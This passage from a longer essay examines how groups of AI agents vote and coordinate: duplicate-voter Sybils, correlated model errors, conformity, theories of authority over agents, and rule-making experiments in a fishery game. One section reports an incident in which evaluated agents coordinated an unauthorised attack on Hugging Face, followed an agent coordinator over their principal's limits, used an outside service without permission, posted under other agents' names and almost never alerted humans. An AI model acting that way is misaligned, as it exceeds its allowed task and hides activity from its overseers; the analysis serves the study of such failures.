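If the fifth laboratory adds one copy, σ is 1/6, and a change needs four of the six votes, at least three of which must come from the five genuine voters. With four copies, σ is 4/9, and no threshold gives both guarantees. The group also has to estimate σ, and each genuine voter who abstains increases the Sybils' share of the votes cast. *Safe Voting* (2020) deals with abstention and Sybils together.

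Like other supermajority rules, this method favours the status quo. If the cap is already in force, the copies cannot repeal it. But if the fifth laboratory had registered two copies before the group adopted any cap, the other four laboratories could not have passed one. There would have been seven votes, and with σ at 2/7, a change would have needed five votes. The liveness guarantee would not have helped the four, because it covers only changes that all the genuine voters want.

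In older work on voting, "clones" are similar candidates rather than copied voters. In "Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules" (1987), Nicolaus Tideman recalled running for class treasurer at twelve. His opponent was a girl named Michelle, so he also nominated her best friend, and he won with 13 votes against 12 and 11. Tideman wanted rules under which adding a similar candidate neither helps nor harms the others. A rule can meet this standard and still count five ballots from one firm as five votes.

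### Instances, models, principals and stakes

If the group can trace agents to their owners, it can choose what to count. Suppose the fifth laboratory runs five instances and the other four run one each. Two of those four use the same model as the fifth, and the other two each use a different model. The fifth laboratory uses 40% of the machine's hours, and the others use 15% each.

| How the group counts | Total votes | The fifth laboratory's share |
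|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 9 | 5 votes, or 56% |
| One vote per model | 3 | 1 vote, shared with two other laboratories |
| One vote per principal | 5 | 1 vote, or 20% |
| By stake, measured in hours used | 100 | 40 votes, or 40% |

Counting instances favors whoever can pay for the most copies. It would make more sense if each instance had interests of its own, a possibility that Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman consider in "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society". They point out that one person, one vote is hard to combine with unlimited copying, because a faction could win by making enough copies of its supporters. A society could restrict copying or make copies share a vote. Sharing seems fair when the copies are new, but less fair if they then live separate lives for years. Each of a thousand copies would have a thousandth of a vote, though a bad law might hurt each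 of them as much as anyone else.

Counting *models* would make rivals share one vote. Three laboratories whose agents run on the same model may want caps of 6, 10 and 20 hours. Their agents may reason alike, but they act for different people. A laboratory could also alter its model slightly to claim a separate vote.

Counting *principals* fits the idea that agents are delegates, and a laboratory gains no extra votes by starting more instances. Signed delegation tokens could show which laboratory each instance acts for. A firm might still register subsidiaries as separate principals, though this usually takes more effort than starting another instance. Another objection is that a laboratory with 400 researchers would get the same vote as one person with a laptop.

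Counting by *stake* is meant to answer that complaint. Murad Farzulla proposes a version in *The Axiom of Consent*, a preprint that first appeared in January 2026, but it is not an accepted standard. Under his proposal, everyone with a positive stake in a decision belongs to the affected set, and the decision is authorised if those who consent hold at least a share θ of the total stake. The axiom itself sets θ at 1, which gives everyone in the set a veto, however small their stake. The sizes of the stakes matter only at lower thresholds, which Farzulla treats as departures from the axiom.

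Copying does not increase a stake, so five instances that together use 40% of the hours still hold 40% of the votes. Farzulla notes that a reward in a computer program may be an engineering signal rather than a measure of an agent's welfare, so giving an instance a goal would not by itself give it a stake. People do not lose their stake by keeping quiet, because Farzulla would decide who is affected by assessing in advance who is exposed to the consequences, rather than by waiting for complaints.

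The result depends on how the group measures stakes. If the fifth laboratory and one other consent to a proposal, they hold 55% of the stake measured in hours, which is enough for a simple majority. If stake is instead measured by what a laboratory would lose by missing a deadline, and all five would lose the same amount, the two hold only 40%. Farzulla recommends checking every plausible measure and reporting the case as unresolved when they give different results. That is reasonable for a researcher, but the cluster still needs a decision on whether it has a cap. Farzulla also leaves others to defend a rule for who belongs to the affected set, so the boundary problem remains.

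For the cap, one vote per principal seems the best starting point. The laboratories are the ones that must comply, and weighting votes by hours of use would give the most say over the cap to the laboratory that uses the machine most.

### When a thousand votes are worth five

When the laboratories vote on a question of fact, such as how many hours of use the machine can bear, they also need to know how much information each extra ballot adds.

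Under the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), if voters are each right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If 101 such voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But 101 copies of one of these voters that always give the same answer are right only 60% of the time.

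Most groups fall between these extremes. A rough formula gives the effective number of voters:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, every voter counts in full, and if *r* is 1, the whole group counts as one. With *r* at 0.2, a thousand agents count for about five. Adding more hardly helps, because, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

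The formula describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* proves that when voters' errors have shared causes, the majority of a very large group is wrong on exactly those questions where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose two large groups have members who are right 60% of the time on average. In the first, each member has a 70% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, so the majority will be right 80% of the time. In the second, each member has an 80% chance on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, so the majority will be right only 50% of the time, and the group would do better to ask one member. Yet the correlation is about 0.17 in both groups.

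The margin also matters, because a minority that loses a close vote has less reason to think it was mistaken. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when they split eight to six.

### How alike are the models?

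Extra instances of the same model add very little information to a collective decision. When *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had language models vote on behalf of people, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those people. In a test of rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that thirty answers from one small model typically gave about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, compared with about 1.65 for thirty answers from different models.

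Even stronger models from different companies don't judge independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

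A more independent group of judges can still be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, making ten judges. On the same cases, these ten counted as 3.75 independent judges, but their majority was right only 60% of the time, with ties counted as wrong, compared with 93% for the majority of the three stronger models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The nine counted as about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%, while nine independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human readers as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be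 reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

That explanation is less plausible for legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Better models may share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that the more accurate ones had more highly correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differed. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

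One vote per model is therefore a poor rule for factual questions too. If five agents running on three models agree that the machine can handle 50 hours a day, the laboratories would learn more by checking the log of past crashes than by asking a sixth agent.

### Voters that watch each other

Agents can also lose their independence during a vote by copying one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), using ten models that are now old: Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

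All the agents in a group ran on the same model. The opinions were arbitrary letters, and half the agents started with one letter and half with another. At each step the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and nobody told them to agree. In groups of fifty, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached complete agreement in all twenty simulations, with each agent choosing about ten times, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never reached it.

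For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, one formula fitted the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

Here *m* is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, and β, the *majority force*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, *m* is 0.2, and an agent joins the majority about 60% of the time when β is 1 and 77% when β is 3.

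A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of its size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

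These limits may reflect how well a model reads a long list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements with six models and found that agents recognised strong majorities in groups of every size, but had more trouble detecting weak ones as the list grew. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, so the explanation is not settled. Group size also has different effects in other settings. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a name, larger groups settle on one more predictably.

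The opinions in De Marzo's experiment had no right answer, so following the majority was not a mistake. A later experiment by the same team used questions with right answers. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models that always matched the length of a line correctly when asked alone began to choose the wrong line after reading that a group had chosen it. They did so more often when the researchers described the group as scientists or judges than when they described it as children or chatbots.

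Conformity makes copied voters more dangerous because the copies can also influence genuine voters. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B. On a question about gender, the group adopted the added agents' view, against the model's own leaning, and kept it after the researchers removed those agents. On energy policy, even 225 such agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily.

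Suppose the fifth laboratory's copies announce their votes early, and the operator deletes them just before the count. If the other agents have already changed their votes to match, the deletion won't undo those changes. The operator could reduce this risk by collecting sealed ballots before any agent learns how the others voted.

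## Can one AI agent have authority over another?

If the laboratories voted on every job, their agents would spend much of the day voting. The laboratories might instead set up a coordinator that tells the other agents when to start, pause or move their work. Suppose the coordinator orders the fifth laboratory's agent to pause a job the agent thinks should keep running. The agent might pause to avoid trouble, or because it treats the order as good advice. But if the coordinator has authority over the agent, the agent has a duty to pause because the coordinator told it to.

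### Wolff's case against obedience

In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that nobody can have this kind of authority over a responsible adult. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can reason about how to act, so they are responsible for what they do.
2. A responsible person has a duty to work out for herself what she ought to do. She may take advice, but the final judgement must be hers.
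3. Obeying a command means doing what someone says because he says it.
4. Someone who obeys has therefore let another person make a judgement that she had a duty to make.

Wolff accepted that people can have good reasons to follow orders. A passenger on a sinking ship may do what the captain says because the other passengers are doing so and adding to the confusion would be dangerous. In his view, she is acting on her own judgement, not recognising the captain's authority. He thought authority could be legitimate in theory in only one case, a direct democracy in which laws pass only if everyone votes for them, because each citizen then obeys only laws she has chosen.

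Philosophers call Wolff an *a priori* anarchist because he thinks the idea of legitimate authority conflicts with autonomy. Simmons is an *a posteriori* anarchist because he objects only that so few citizens have consented. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* refers readers to Simmons for this distinction.

Wolff's argument starts from a person's responsibility for her own actions. Few people would hold a current AI agent responsible in that sense, but its laboratory is responsible for what it does. If the agent damaged the shared machine, the laboratory would have a poor excuse if it said that another laboratory's agent had ordered the action. Wolff's challenge therefore applies to any laboratory that lets its agent take orders from others.

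### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known answer to Wolff. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) calls Raz's account the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) reads it as giving all authority, including that of parents and governments, the same structure, so it is reasonable to try applying it to software.

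Raz's account has three main parts:

- The *dependence thesis* requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- The *normal justification thesis* gives the usual way to show that someone has authority over another person. It is to show that she would probably act better on the reasons she already has if she accepted his directives as binding than if she tried to act on those reasons directly.
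- The *pre-emption thesis* holds that a directive replaces some of her other reasons, instead of being one more reason to weigh against them.

Raz gives the example of an arbitrator whom two people ask to settle a dispute. The arbitrator should decide on the merits, regardless of which outcome would suit him. Once he has decided, neither person can cite those merits as a reason not to comply, because he has already taken them into account. Counting them again would defeat the purpose of asking him.

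Pre-emption also distinguishes an order from a request. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, compares a colleague who asks an employee to attend a meeting with a boss who tells her to. The employee can weigh her colleague's request against her other work, but her boss's instruction settles what her job requires, even if she is very busy.

Raz adds an *independence condition*, which limits authority to matters where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. A careers adviser might choose a better job for a client than the client would, but the client has good reason to choose her own work, so the adviser has no authority over that choice.

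In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz argues that people keep their self-reliance under an authority because they use their own judgement to recognise it, as they do when they take advice or trust an instrument. Wolff could reply that treating an authority like a reliable instrument isn't obeying it. But on Raz's account, people act on an authority's directive even when they have looked at the case themselves and disagree. The dispute is therefore about whether it can be rational to set aside one's own view like this.

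### Following a coordinator that is right more often

Suppose that the agent and the coordinator judge the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a job will finish before its deadline. The agent is right 70 times and the coordinator 80 times. If their mistakes are independent, we would expect these results:

| | Coordinator right | Coordinator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 56 | 14 |
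| Agent wrong | 24 | 6 |

If the agent always follows the coordinator, it is right in 80 of the 100 cases. If it follows only when it already agrees, it acts on its own judgement every time and is right in 70. The agent and the coordinator agree in 62 cases, and in those the order makes no difference. In the other 38, the coordinator is right 24 times and the agent 14 times.

Raz argued that giving an authority's view extra weight but still overruling it sometimes does worse than simply following it. If the agent overrules the coordinator in half of their disagreements, with no way of telling which half to choose, it will decide correctly about 75 times. Each time it overrules the coordinator, it is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

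This holds even if the coordinator's and the agent's mistakes are correlated. The two would disagree less often, but the coordinator would still be right in ten more of those disagreements than the agent.

The example supports Raz against the view that it is always irrational to act on an order one disagrees with. It leaves open whether the coordinator has a right to the agent's compliance, and it works only under fairly strict assumptions.

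### Where the arithmetic stops

The agent may be better than the coordinator in some domains. Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time overall, while the coordinator is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. A fifth of the questions are about the agent's own program, and the agent gets 95% of those right but only about 64% of the others. It should then use its own judgement about its program and follow the coordinator on the other questions. This would make it right 83% of the time, compared with 80% if it always followed the coordinator.

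Raz can accept this, because on his account authority extends only to matters where following it works better than deciding for oneself. He also thinks that an authority's directives may lose their force when it makes a clear mistake, even a small one. If someone adds thirty numbers, all but one of them whole, and reports a whole number as the total, anybody can see the error without redoing the sum. An agent could likewise reject an order to start a job on a machine that it can see is switched off, without reconsidering every order it receives.

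*Unknown reliability.* The agent does not know the 70% and 80% figures at the start. If it compares results on only ten questions, a coordinator that is no better than the agent will still outscore it about 40% of the time (assuming both are right 75% of the time). The agent would need around 150 questions before a ten-point gap was twice the typical error from chance. Agents that exist for only a few minutes won't see that many, so somebody else has to keep the record.

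When agents act for different principals, a coordinator can be right about what serves one laboratory and wrong about what serves another. Suppose it finds the best schedule for the whole cluster 80 times in 100, but in 20 of those 80 the schedule unfairly disadvantages the fifth laboratory. For that laboratory, the coordinator's orders are right in only 60 cases, plus any in which its mistakes happen to help. The laboratory's agent might do better by deciding for itself. Only unfair disadvantages count here, because Raz's reasons include moral ones and the laboratory already has a reason to accept its fair share of delay.

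A coordinator can also be useful without knowing more than anyone else. If five agents each choose one of ten equally good time slots at random, they avoid all clashes only about 30% of the time. A coordinator that assigns each agent a different slot by drawing lots would prevent clashes every time. Which slots are right for an agent depends only on which ones the others take, so the agents gain nothing by comparing the coordinator's accuracy with their own.

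This kind of coordination works only if most of the agents follow. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) quotes Raz's view that there is a strong case for denying legitimacy to any political authority that people do not in fact obey. If the other four agents ignored even an excellent coordinator, the fifth would have no reason to use its assigned slot, since another agent might already be using it.

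### The smoker and the stranger

Many critics of Raz make a version of Estlund's objection to the expert who wants to be boss. Kenneth Einar Himma did so in a 2007 article whose title begins "Just 'Cause You're Smarter Than Me". Adams illustrates the objection with a stranger who orders a smoker on the street to stop smoking. The smoker might well be better off if he obeyed, but he is likely to ask who the stranger thinks he is. Adams argues that anyone who gives a command claims a superior position and must be able to justify taking it, even if the other person would be rational to defer.

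Raz's independence condition is a good reply to this example. It allows the smoker to run his own life, even badly, so the stranger has no authority over him. The reply is weaker for an AI agent, which may have no interest in making its own choices. Without that interest, any better-informed agent on the network could apparently have authority over it.

The reply can be repaired by considering the laboratory's staff, who have an interest in controlling who directs their agent even if the agent has no such interest itself. They may also reasonably want to choose their own research. A coordinator would still have no authority over what the fifth laboratory studies, even if it could pick better topics.

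Stephen Darwall's objection goes further. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he argues that authority always involves a right to make demands of someone and hold her accountable for meeting them. If you are standing on my foot, I can demand that you get off, and complain if you don't. I have that standing because I am a person and it is my foot, whether or not I have any expertise. According to Star and Delmas, Darwall thinks superior knowledge cannot create such a standing. Treating an expert's word as binding might be useful, but that is the wrong kind of reason to think it *is* binding, just as the comfort of believing something is no evidence that it is true.

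Star and Delmas side with Raz, using the example of a speed limit. A driver does better over time by keeping to the posted limit than by trying to work out the fastest safe speed for each stretch of road. On Raz's account, this makes the limit a genuine reason to go no faster, not merely something she should treat as a reason. The example shows that a directive can replace a driver's own calculations. But most drivers also think other road users could complain if a driver ignored the limit, so the example is weaker evidence that a directive can be binding when nobody has standing to complain.

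Darwall argues that people who make demands of one another must see each other as free, rational and accountable. If current AI agents do not meet that description, none of them can have authority of its own. A coordinator could still deliver a demand from someone who has authority. If the five laboratories agreed to follow the coordinator's schedule, the other four could complain to the fifth laboratory when its agent ignored an order.

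In *The Role of Authority* (2011), Scott Hershovitz argues that chefs, teachers and parents have authority because they hold roles in practices, and that justifying their authority requires justifying those practices. Being able to do an authority's job is not enough, so a diner who cooks better than the chef has no authority to direct the kitchen staff.

A coordinator's authority seems to come from its role more than from being a wise adviser. The laboratories create the role, decide what it covers and put an agent in it. If they replace that agent with one that runs on another model, the authority passes to the new agent, however good the old one's forecasts were.

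Raz's defenders can reply that his test still applies to the role itself. Kitchens have chefs largely because the staff cook better under one person's direction, and a role that helped nobody under it would be hard to justify. But Hershovitz's account explains why the benefits of having a chef don't give every talented cook authority. The two views fit together reasonably well for coordinators. The role needs to serve the laboratories, and the agent giving orders needs to hold that role.

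### Can the agent tell that the coordinator qualifies?

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz also requires that subjects be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Authority is meant to help people act better on their reasons, and they cannot use it reliably if they only guess whom to follow. They do not need to investigate every authority they obey, but if they did, an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would have to show them whether it is legitimate.

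Kirby argues that this creates a dilemma for Raz. If subjects must reliably believe that an authority qualifies, then Raz's answer to Wolff works, because subjects use their own judgement to decide whom to follow. But Raz also wants a government with true beliefs about the good life to have authority over citizens who reject those beliefs, and such citizens will not believe that it qualifies. If Raz drops the requirement, the government can have authority over these citizens, but he loses his answer to Wolff. Placani (2021) doubts that authorities can feasibly meet the requirement.

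There is a strong practical reason to keep the requirement for AI agents. An agent that can't tell a qualified coordinator from an impostor will obey either. But people can do some of the checking for the agent. The laboratory's engineers could study the coordinator's past results and register it as a source of orders on scheduling. The agent would then only have to confirm that an order came from that coordinator and was about scheduling. This would also meet Wolff's concern about responsibility, because people at the laboratory would have decided which coordinator their agent should follow.

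An authority is harder to check when it is far more capable than its subjects. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and the ruled have roughly similar minds. Even Raz's test, which doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, requires them to assess its record. Rost's framework has six tests for giving an artificial agent a governing role: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the agent, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress.

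Rost applies the framework to a hypothetical superintelligence that governs people within set limits, and finds structural failures on four of the six tests. Rost thinks better institutions might fix the failures on two tests, limited scope and resilience. The other two would need new theory, because citizens could not understand the reasons for decisions or effectively contest the power of an agent that would always be more capable than they were. Rost also warns that the tests would start to fail together, since they all rely on people's ability to oversee the agent.

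This is one author's framework, and a proposal that fails any one of the six tests fails overall, although Rost admits that existing institutions do not pass all six perfectly. The framework is also about an AI system that governs people. Like those people, a small, cheap agent that takes orders from a much stronger model may be unable to follow the model's reasoning. But its laboratory could still count missed deadlines, just as people can check a weather forecaster's record without understanding meteorology, as long as they see the weather the next day. They would learn much less from the record of a coordinator whose decisions took years to show results, or one that wrote the only log of what happened.

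### What a coordinator cannot permit

Consent has a small role in Raz's theory. Kirby explains that it can express trust in an authority and might be enough to justify one that nearly meets the other conditions, but it cannot normally create authority. A delegate, by contrast, needs a grant of authority for everything it does on its principal's behalf. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) counts the rules on scope of authority and on subagents among the parts of agency law most relevant to AI agents. Under those rules, a coordinator cannot grant a permission it doesn't have.

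Suppose four laboratories let their agents pause, delay or move jobs when the coordinator tells them to, but a fifth lets its agent only pause them. The coordinator can order all five agents to pause jobs. If it orders the fifth laboratory's agent to move a job, the agent should refuse or ask its laboratory, even if moving the job is an excellent idea.

Suppose one agent wants to delete a sixth laboratory's files to free up space. None of the five laboratories has a right to delete them, and all five have told their agents to leave other people's files alone. Approval from the other four agents would not make the deletion permissible. An elected leader could not allow it either, because the agents that elected it have no such permission to pass on. This is close to Locke's point that people cannot give a government a power over themselves that they never had.

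Agents can still give each other some permissions. If the third laboratory owned the files and had authorised its agent to decide which to keep, that agent could let another agent delete them. The permission would come from the third laboratory, and the deleting agent's own laboratory would also have to allow it to do the work.

This limit is usually compatible with Raz's test. A principal's legitimate instructions are among the reasons that apply to its agent, so an order to break them will rarely help the agent act better on those reasons. The limit and the test conflict when the principal's instructions are wrongful. If the fifth laboratory told its agent to flood the queue so that nobody else could use the machine, and the coordinator told the agent to stop, the agent should stop. Its laboratory had no right to give the instruction, so the agent needs no permission to disregard it.

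Agents should not obey every order to stop, because a rival could send such orders to keep the fifth laboratory's jobs off the machine. An order to stop usually does less damage than an order to act, but the agent still needs to know who sent it and why.

### How agents directed one another at OpenAI

AI agents at OpenAI have taken orders from other agents on a shared message board. In July 2026, agents that the company was evaluating used the board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which nobody had authorised. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly using AI agents that made mistakes, so many of their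 figures are approximate.

One agent became an important coordinator, though it was only partly self-appointed. The agent that had started the board was running out of budget when another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The older agent gave the newcomer its notes and made it the successor. The newcomer then sent other agents hundreds of assignments, an estimated tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of the work on. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

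This coordinator had some de facto authority, but probably less than these figures suggest. The investigators' software examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and listed an assignment or a division of labour among the motives of only 25. Nearly all of them also expected to learn something useful for their own tasks. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which may explain why they were ready to follow one another.

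The agents' HOLD and VETO signals sometimes worked well. When the agent responsible for a shared file did not respond, another agent looked at how the group had handled an earlier delay, announced a countdown and acted only after nobody vetoed its plan. The first agent later thanked it for taking over. Another agent made a riskier proposal and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. By Simmons's conditions, their silence was not consent, because they did not have a reasonable amount of time to object.

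After some agents posted under other agents' names, a few began to sign their messages, and at least 19 had done so by 13 July. Signatures let an agent check that two messages came from the same sender. But each sender chose its own name, and a signature did not show that the sender was entitled to direct anyone. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The coordinator also assigned some agents to recruit others for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. One agent that had promised to take part reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," but then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to honour its commitment, saying that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent apparently decided to go ahead.

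This looks very much like the obedience that worried Wolff, and Raz's account would not justify it. Under the normal justification thesis, the test is whether the recruit would act better on its own reasons by following the coordinator. The coordinator could argue that the group learned things no agent could have learned alone, which the investigators think is true, but that would not meet this test. The recruit was working for OpenAI on a task with explicit limits, and the experiment served a project that broke those limits. The recruit's promise could not make up for this, because it had no permission to give away its principal's task.

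All of the agents worked for OpenAI, so the problem was not conflicting principals. The coordinator could not pass Raz's test for any of them when it told them to do what OpenAI had forbidden. Some agents still treated the board as having the authority to decide what they were allowed to do. One found access to an outside service that it had no right to use, saw no HOLD against using it, and concluded that it was free to explore. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, and none in which one tried to do so.

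A few agents refused, including one that decided the activity was malicious and took no part in it. Another agent wanted to email a researcher outside the company to ask for access to a private dataset, and first asked the board to consent or veto. One agent vetoed the email because it would probably be unwelcome and fell outside the task, and the agent that had asked dropped the idea. It was right to do so, even though the other agent had no authority over it, because those objections applied before anyone raised them. A "yes" from another agent would not have authorised the email.

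## What do AI agents do when they can make their own rules?

The agents on OpenAI's message board made up their rules during an attack, so it is hard to tell what effect the rules had. Researchers have also set up small communities of agents that make rules under controlled conditions. Several of these communities share a resource that runs out if everyone takes as much as they like, which is roughly the problem the five laboratories have with their cluster.

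### A lake that can run out of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a game that later experiments build on. In its fishery version, agents share a lake, and each decides every month how many tons of fish to catch. The remaining fish breed. If the agents take too much, the stock collapses for good, and if they take too little, they miss out on food. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or with factories that pollute.

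*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the shared resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) puts the survival rate of even the best agents below 54%. The models tested were from 2024. The agents could negotiate, but they had no way to turn an agreement into a rule that the game would enforce.

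### Laws written as code

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave them one. In this version, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents fish for up to twelve rounds, and each round works as follows:

1. Each agent decides how much to catch.
2. The agents discuss possible rules, and each may propose one law, written as a short computer program.
3. Software runs every proposal on a copy of the game. If a law breaks the game's fixed rules, for example by creating fish from nothing, its author sees the error and may revise it up to twice.
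4. The agents vote. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary of each law and a preview of what it would change immediately.
5. Laws that win a majority take effect and run again every round until the agents repeal them.

A law can cap catches, penalise agents that exceed the cap, move fish between the agents' savings and a common treasury, or expel members. These laws are binding only in the sense that the software carries them out; agents may or may not have a duty to comply.

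Each agent needs seven fish a round. An agent whose catch and savings fall short starves and leaves the game. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. In the plentiful version the capacity stays at 100, so the five agents can take 50 fish a round indefinitely and need only 35. In the harshest version the capacity soon falls to 56, and the lake then yields 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. In a middle version five agents can barely survive if they save the early surplus.

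Rehm ran each version, with and without law-making, five times on each of eight models, for 40 runs per condition. All the agents in a run used the same model. The eight models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, but none of the most capable models of 2026.

A run succeeded if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved. Expulsion did not count as starvation, so a community that expelled four members and fed the fifth was a success.

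### Self-rule in good times and bad

When fish were plentiful, 21 of the 40 communities succeeded without laws (52.5%) and 30 succeeded with them (75.0%). In a single test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm ran six such tests, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%, so the gain is not statistically significant. The gain also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs without laws to four with them, which accounts for nearly half of the overall gain, while Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

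Under scarcity, laws made little or no difference. In the middle version, two communities succeeded with laws and two without them. In the harshest version, one succeeded with laws and none without them.

The only success was a law, proposed by an agent running on Sonnet 4.5, that expelled four of the five members, including the agent that proposed it. It passed by three votes to two, and three of the four agents it expelled voted for it. In notes in the code, the proposing agent promised a "fair lottery", but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Since all five had started together, the order of a list probably decided who stayed.

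Across all three versions the agents made 2,171 valid proposals:

| What the law did | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Capped catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Redistributed fish | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expelled someone whom the preview named | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Could expel someone, but the preview named nobody | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Almost all expulsion laws set a criterion in their code instead of naming an agent, and a preview then showed which agents met it. After seeing the preview, agents often turned against laws they had written themselves. In the harshest version, under ordinary voting or with a stocked treasury, agents voted for their own expulsion law 66% of the time when the preview named only others, and 19% of the time when it named the law's author.

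Rehm's conclusion that the agents could write the laws that would have saved the group but would not pass them is only partly fair to the voters. In the harshest version, the lake could feed four agents if the stock was healthy, so expelling one agent in time would have been enough. But 91 of the 118 laws in that version that named a victim would have expelled two or more. An agent could reasonably vote against a law that expelled more members than the shortage required.

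### A dictator, more reasoning or a full treasury

Rehm also tried three separate changes to the harshest version: letting one agent pass its own laws without a vote, letting all the agents reason at length before proposing and deciding, and starting the treasury with 100 fish.

| Condition | Successful runs | Laws passed per run | Expulsion laws passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 1 of 40 | 3.7 | 5 of 147 |
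| Dictator | 6 of 40 | 3.3 | 32 of 32 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 of 40 | 10.6 | 47 of 156 |
| Stocked treasury | 11 of 40 | 5.0 | 5 of 49 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each led to eleven successes. All eleven communities that succeeded with extended reasoning had expelled somebody, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members. Five agents need seven more fish a round than the lake yields at its lowest, so the treasury's 100 fish could cover that gap for fourteen rounds, which is longer than the game lasts. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the fish, and five of the eight models never succeeded with the treasury.

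The dictator's result is harder to interpret. Its improvement over majority voting could be chance (*p* = 0.062), and all six successes came from two models. If the vote had been the only obstacle, removing it should have helped more. But dictators passed slightly fewer laws than majorities did, so the experiment doesn't show what a more active dictator would have achieved. The game also protected dictators from expulsion, so their laws never exposed them to the risk the other four faced.

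### Electing a leader instead

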